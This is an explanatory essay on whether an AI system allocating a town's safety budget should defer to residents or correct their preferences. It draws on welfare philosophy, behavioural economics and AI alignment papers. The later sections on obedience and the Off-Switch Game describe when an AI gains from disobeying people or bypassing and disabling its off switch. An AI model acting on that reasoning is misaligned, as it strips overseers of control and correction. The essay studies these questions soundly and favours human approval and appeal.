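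Deference is harder to defend when people's wants are a poor guide to their own good or when other people bear the risk. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences people reveal may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning adjusted to their circumstances. Residents may ask for little road safety, for example, because they have got used to deaths on their roads. A majority may be entitled to accept a risk for itself, but it isn't obviously entitled to impose that risk on a child who has no vote and may be the next person killed at a junction.

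### What residents would want if they knew more

*Full-information accounts* say that what is good for a person depends on what they would prefer if they were fully informed. The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. His example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

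Railton asks what a fully informed person would want for their actual, less informed self, which may differ from what they would want in their informed state. A resident who fully grasped how unlikely a leak was might sleep well and not need the work on the depot. She could still advise her actual, frightened self to vote for it, if nothing else would let that self sleep. So a fully informed person wouldn't necessarily recommend the junctions.

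The philosopher David Sobel doubted that one person could hold all the relevant information. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that comparing possible lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, but that knowing some lives this way makes it impossible to know others. For example, someone who has lived in a big city can't experience village life the way a villager who has known nothing else does. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that anyone who took in so much information would become a different sort of person. The actual person could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should count.

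One resident might first learn vividly what it is like to lose a child at a junction, and another what it is like to flee a poisonous cloud at night. If each then learned the rest and they still disagreed, it would be unclear whose view reflected what an informed resident wants. The same problem could arise with a single resident, whose final view might depend on which of these things they learned first.

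Defenders of informed preferences can respond by requiring less information. Nobody has to know every possible life to find out how often depots leak, so the system could correct only mistaken beliefs about the facts on which this choice depends. It could also consider several informed versions of a resident, each familiar with a different kind of life, and act only where they agree. These replies work well when a resident wrongly thinks the depot work will save more lives, but they give no reason to overrule her neighbour, who knows the figures and objects to having a danger imposed on him.

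Loeb (1995) thinks full-information theories survive criticism because they appeal to two powerful intuitions. Roughly, these are that what is good for people should be able to motivate them, and that people find out what is good for them by learning more. He argues that no single theory can fully accommodate both. The more the system improves on what a resident knows, the less likely she is to recognise the result as something she cares about.

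*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, quotes a further objection to giving informed wants more weight than the wants a person already has. If wants are evidence of some independent fact, better-informed wants are better evidence. But people who hold these theories usually think that informed wants make something good, and then it is less clear why those wants should count for more. The number of lives each plan saves is an independent fact, but there may be no such fact about whether a death in someone else's leak is worse than a death at one's own steering wheel.

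In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He wanted a future AI to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, but only where those improved wishes converged. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that the developers should not give the system their own values. He also described himself as strongly individualistic, with painful memories of people who thought they knew better than he did.

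The proposal is therefore meant to correct mistakes without letting one group impose its views on the rest. But somebody still has to specify what counts as thinking better, and people who start with very different values may still disagree afterward. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a mathematical simulation will eventually go blank. A long enough education might lead the hunter-gatherer to share the computer scientist's interests, but that wouldn't show he had wanted to study simulations all along.

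Even with their wishes improved, the town's residents might agree that nobody should die needlessly but disagree about the depot. The system would then have no instruction about the budget. Yudkowsky was also writing about a machine far more capable than today's. A present-day system could only guess what residents would think after years of reflection, and nobody could check the guess.

### Judging choices without hidden preferences

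Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) aimed to do this without assuming that people have true preferences behind their behaviour. They say that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, their method does not settle which option is better for the person.

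Suppose a resident would pay up to $30 a year for new depot inspections, but would demand at least $70 to give up inspections that already existed. Bernheim and Rangel could treat the form of the question as an *ancillary condition*, which affects her choice but shouldn't affect an official's evaluation of it. If the inspections cost her $20, she chooses them either way, so they make her better off. If they cost $50, her choice depends on which question she is asked, and the method can't determine whether they make her better off.

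The method can also discard choices that are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding the options, and that contradicts what the person chooses in better conditions. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Bernheim and Rangel would accept brain scans as evidence of a mistake, but also a simple test of what the person knows.

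The town could give residents such a test. If a woman has seen the figures and still thinks leaks kill ten people a year, the system could set her vote aside and use the choice she makes once she understands them. Her neighbour may repeat the official figures correctly but not believe them. To conclude that he has misunderstood his options, the system would have to assume that the figures are correct, and they came from the depot's owner. Residents who accept the figures and still choose the depot have made no mistake by this definition, so the system would keep their choice.

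Asking residents which of their own answers should count doesn't solve the problem either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the reply is just another choice, which could conflict with the others. They do allow for paternalism where nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with young children or people with severe dementia, but a resident who is still afraid after hearing an explanation is not much like either.

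In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticised the wider practice of removing mistakes from people's choices to recover what they really want. They think it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. For example, some economists have proposed that a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient should take the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments, estimate how far they exaggerated small probabilities and losses, and remove those distortions. A system that did the same for the town would probably choose the junctions and report that residents had wanted them all along.

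To show what is wrong with this, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake would taste. Unless reason determines how to weigh health against pleasure, SuperReasoner makes no error in reasoning if he also chooses whichever is displayed more prominently, and Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

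A SuperReasoner in the town would know the exact chance of a leak, but he couldn't work out from that how much worse an imposed death is than a death on the road. Infante and colleagues do accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, as when customers who want cheap energy pick the more expensive of two tariffs for the same supply. A resident who votes for the depot only because she thinks it will save more lives is like those customers, because she has told the system her goal and is choosing the worse way to achieve it.

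*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes between rational reasoning and attitudes that fit together rationally, and argues that purification needs only the second. On that view, the system could look for the consistent set of wishes closest to a resident's own without the odd claim that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. But several consistent sets may be equally close. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replied to Sugden's criticisms and set out limitations of Sugden's alternative. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, still held that people's opportunities matter before their welfare. An official who agreed with him would ask whether residents can get what they are willing to pay for, not what is best for them.

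*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the conflict between rival methods as an impossibility result. Some methods require the same verdict in every context, while others defer to the consumer's choices. If residents choose the depot in one survey and the junctions in another, the system can't both follow each choice and give the same advice each time.

### Standards for the system's job

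Another approach is to stop looking for the right version of the residents' preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, compared six things an AI system might follow, and they lead to different plans for the town:

| What the system follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fund the depot, exactly as residents asked |
| Intentions | Ask what they hoped to achieve, and perhaps find a cheaper way to make the depot safe |
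| Revealed preferences | Check whether houses beside the depot sell for less, and infer how much people mind |
| Informed preferences | Fund the junctions if the vote depended on false beliefs |
| Interests | Do whatever leaves residents best off, including how well they sleep |
| Values | Apply principles that residents accept as fair, such as protecting people who can't vote |

Gabriel notes that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that instructions and preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and concludes that people must agree on principles together so that some don't simply impose their views on others. But principles can be vague, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* criticises Gabriel's definition of values for this reason. It proposes that values are the criteria people use when they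 choose, excluding any they care about only as a means to something else. "Depot first" would then be a preference, and "nobody should have to live with a danger that someone else profits from" would be a value. A resident who holds that value might be satisfied if the depot's owner paid for the work, which would leave the town's money for the junctions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) suggests that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which is a narrower aim than satisfying all of its user's preferences. The paper argues that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who marks an answer as harmless is usually judging it by a standard, so the rating is evidence of what that standard requires.

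People have long held similar roles. A good town engineer would tell the council that its plan will probably cause one death a year, put the warning in writing, and then carry out a lawful decision. She would not secretly move the money to the junctions or keep quiet to please the council. She can do all this without a theory of the residents' true preferences.

But somebody has to write the standard, and frightened residents could write their fears into it. A standard can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF and similar methods guide a model with judgments that are fixed when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. If the depot closed, a system trained on last year's ratings might still treat leaks as the town's main concern.

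### When inference does better than obedience

An engineer who always carries out lawful decisions will also carry out bad ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what this costs. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and then choose the best action itself. The *autonomy advantage* measures what the robot gains:

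autonomy advantage = average reward from the robot's choice − average reward from the person's order

Suppose the council often has to choose between two road repairs, one worth 1 unit to the town and the other worth nothing, and it picks the better one 73% of the time. A system that always obeys the council averages 0.73 units per decision. A system that has learned what the council wants from hundreds of its orders can choose the better repair itself nearly every time and average almost 1.

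Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of the evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one. If the person ever errs, the robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn.

The proof assumes that the robot knows how the person's errors arise. A robot that allows only for random errors would mistake an exaggerated fear of leaks for a strong preference, so it would infer the same plan it would have followed by obeying.

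A robot can also do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the system describes each plan only by how many lives it saves in a year:

| Plan | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| Junctions | 1 |
| Depot | 0.01 |
| Spend nothing | 0 |

The junctions are the best plan if residents value lives, and spending nothing would be best only if they wanted people to die. The depot saves fewer lives than the junctions but more than spending nothing, so it can't be the single best plan however much residents care about lives. The system will therefore treat every vote for the depot as a slip, even if the whole town votes for it every year. If the system's model also includes protection from dangers that other people impose, a vote for the depot makes sense.

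In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. But a model with enough features can account for almost any order, including a mistaken one.

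Milli and colleagues also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and records whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This test rightly puts the burden of proof on the town's system, which has to treat a vote it can't explain as a possible sign that its model is wrong before attributing the vote to the residents' error. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

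### The off switch

A system that disagrees with its users might also prevent them from stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

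Suppose the system is deciding whether to ask residents to approve its plan for the junctions. It estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 units to the town and a 40% chance that it does 10 units of harm, perhaps because residents would feel betrayed. Stopping the plan is worth 0. If the system acts without asking, the average result is 2. If it waits for residents to decide and they always judge correctly, the average is 6, because they stop the plan whenever it would do harm.

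| Chance that the plan is good | Act without asking | Wait, if residents never err | Wait, if residents err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

With these payoffs, waiting is better only if residents err less often than the system does. A system with 95% confidence in its plan has reason to bypass residents who err 20% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve and a person who makes errors:

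gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

μ is the robot's average estimate of the plan's worth, and σ² measures its uncertainty. Responsiveness is how strongly the person's decision depends on what the plan is really worth. The robot has more reason to wait if it is unsure and the person's decisions are informative, and less if it is confident and the person decides almost at random. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car with a toddler alone inside, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

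Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too certain about an irrational person has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking. The original game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

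The missing feature makes the off switch less safe. A system that counts only lives is too confident in the junctions, and it classes most residents as irrational because they keep choosing the depot. Both errors give it less reason to wait, so the town would be unwise to let the off switch depend on the system's own estimate of how sensible residents are. The council could control the payments itself, letting the system recommend a plan but not spend anything without approval.

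### Whose facts, and who can appeal

Correcting the residents is easier to justify if people would reach the same view no matter who informed them. The town could check this by randomly assigning volunteers to different presenters, much like the test for biased AI interviewers. If the groups reached similar views, the system would have a stable view to follow. If each group sided with its presenter, whoever chose the presenter would in effect choose the plan.

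At present, the depot's owner, who supplied the figures, or the system's developer, who decided how to present them, would decide what counts as a mistake. Independent experts might help, though they didn't in Happyville. It might be more useful to tell sceptical residents how wrong the figures would have to be to change the result. Work on the depot would save as many lives as work on the junctions only if the chance of a leak were one in ten each year, a hundred times the official estimate. If the risk had been that high for the past 50 years, the chance of having had no leak would be about 0.5%. Residents who remember no leak can check this without trusting the owner.

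The system could also show residents who accept the figures what their vote implies. If they care only about preventing deaths, putting the depot first makes sense only if one death in a leak is at least 100 times as bad as one on the road. Some will probably change their minds when they see that ratio. Others may say that they also value peace of mind, or that the ratio is about right. The system then has no more facts with which to correct them, and pressing them further would be an attempt to change their values.

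The town must also be able to reverse its decision. It could fund the depot for one year, publish the number of road deaths and vote again. If the system overruled the residents instead, they would need a way to challenge its figures in front of people who didn't build it. The families who use the junctions need the same right to challenge the majority, and quickly, because by the system's estimate a year's delay would lead to one death.
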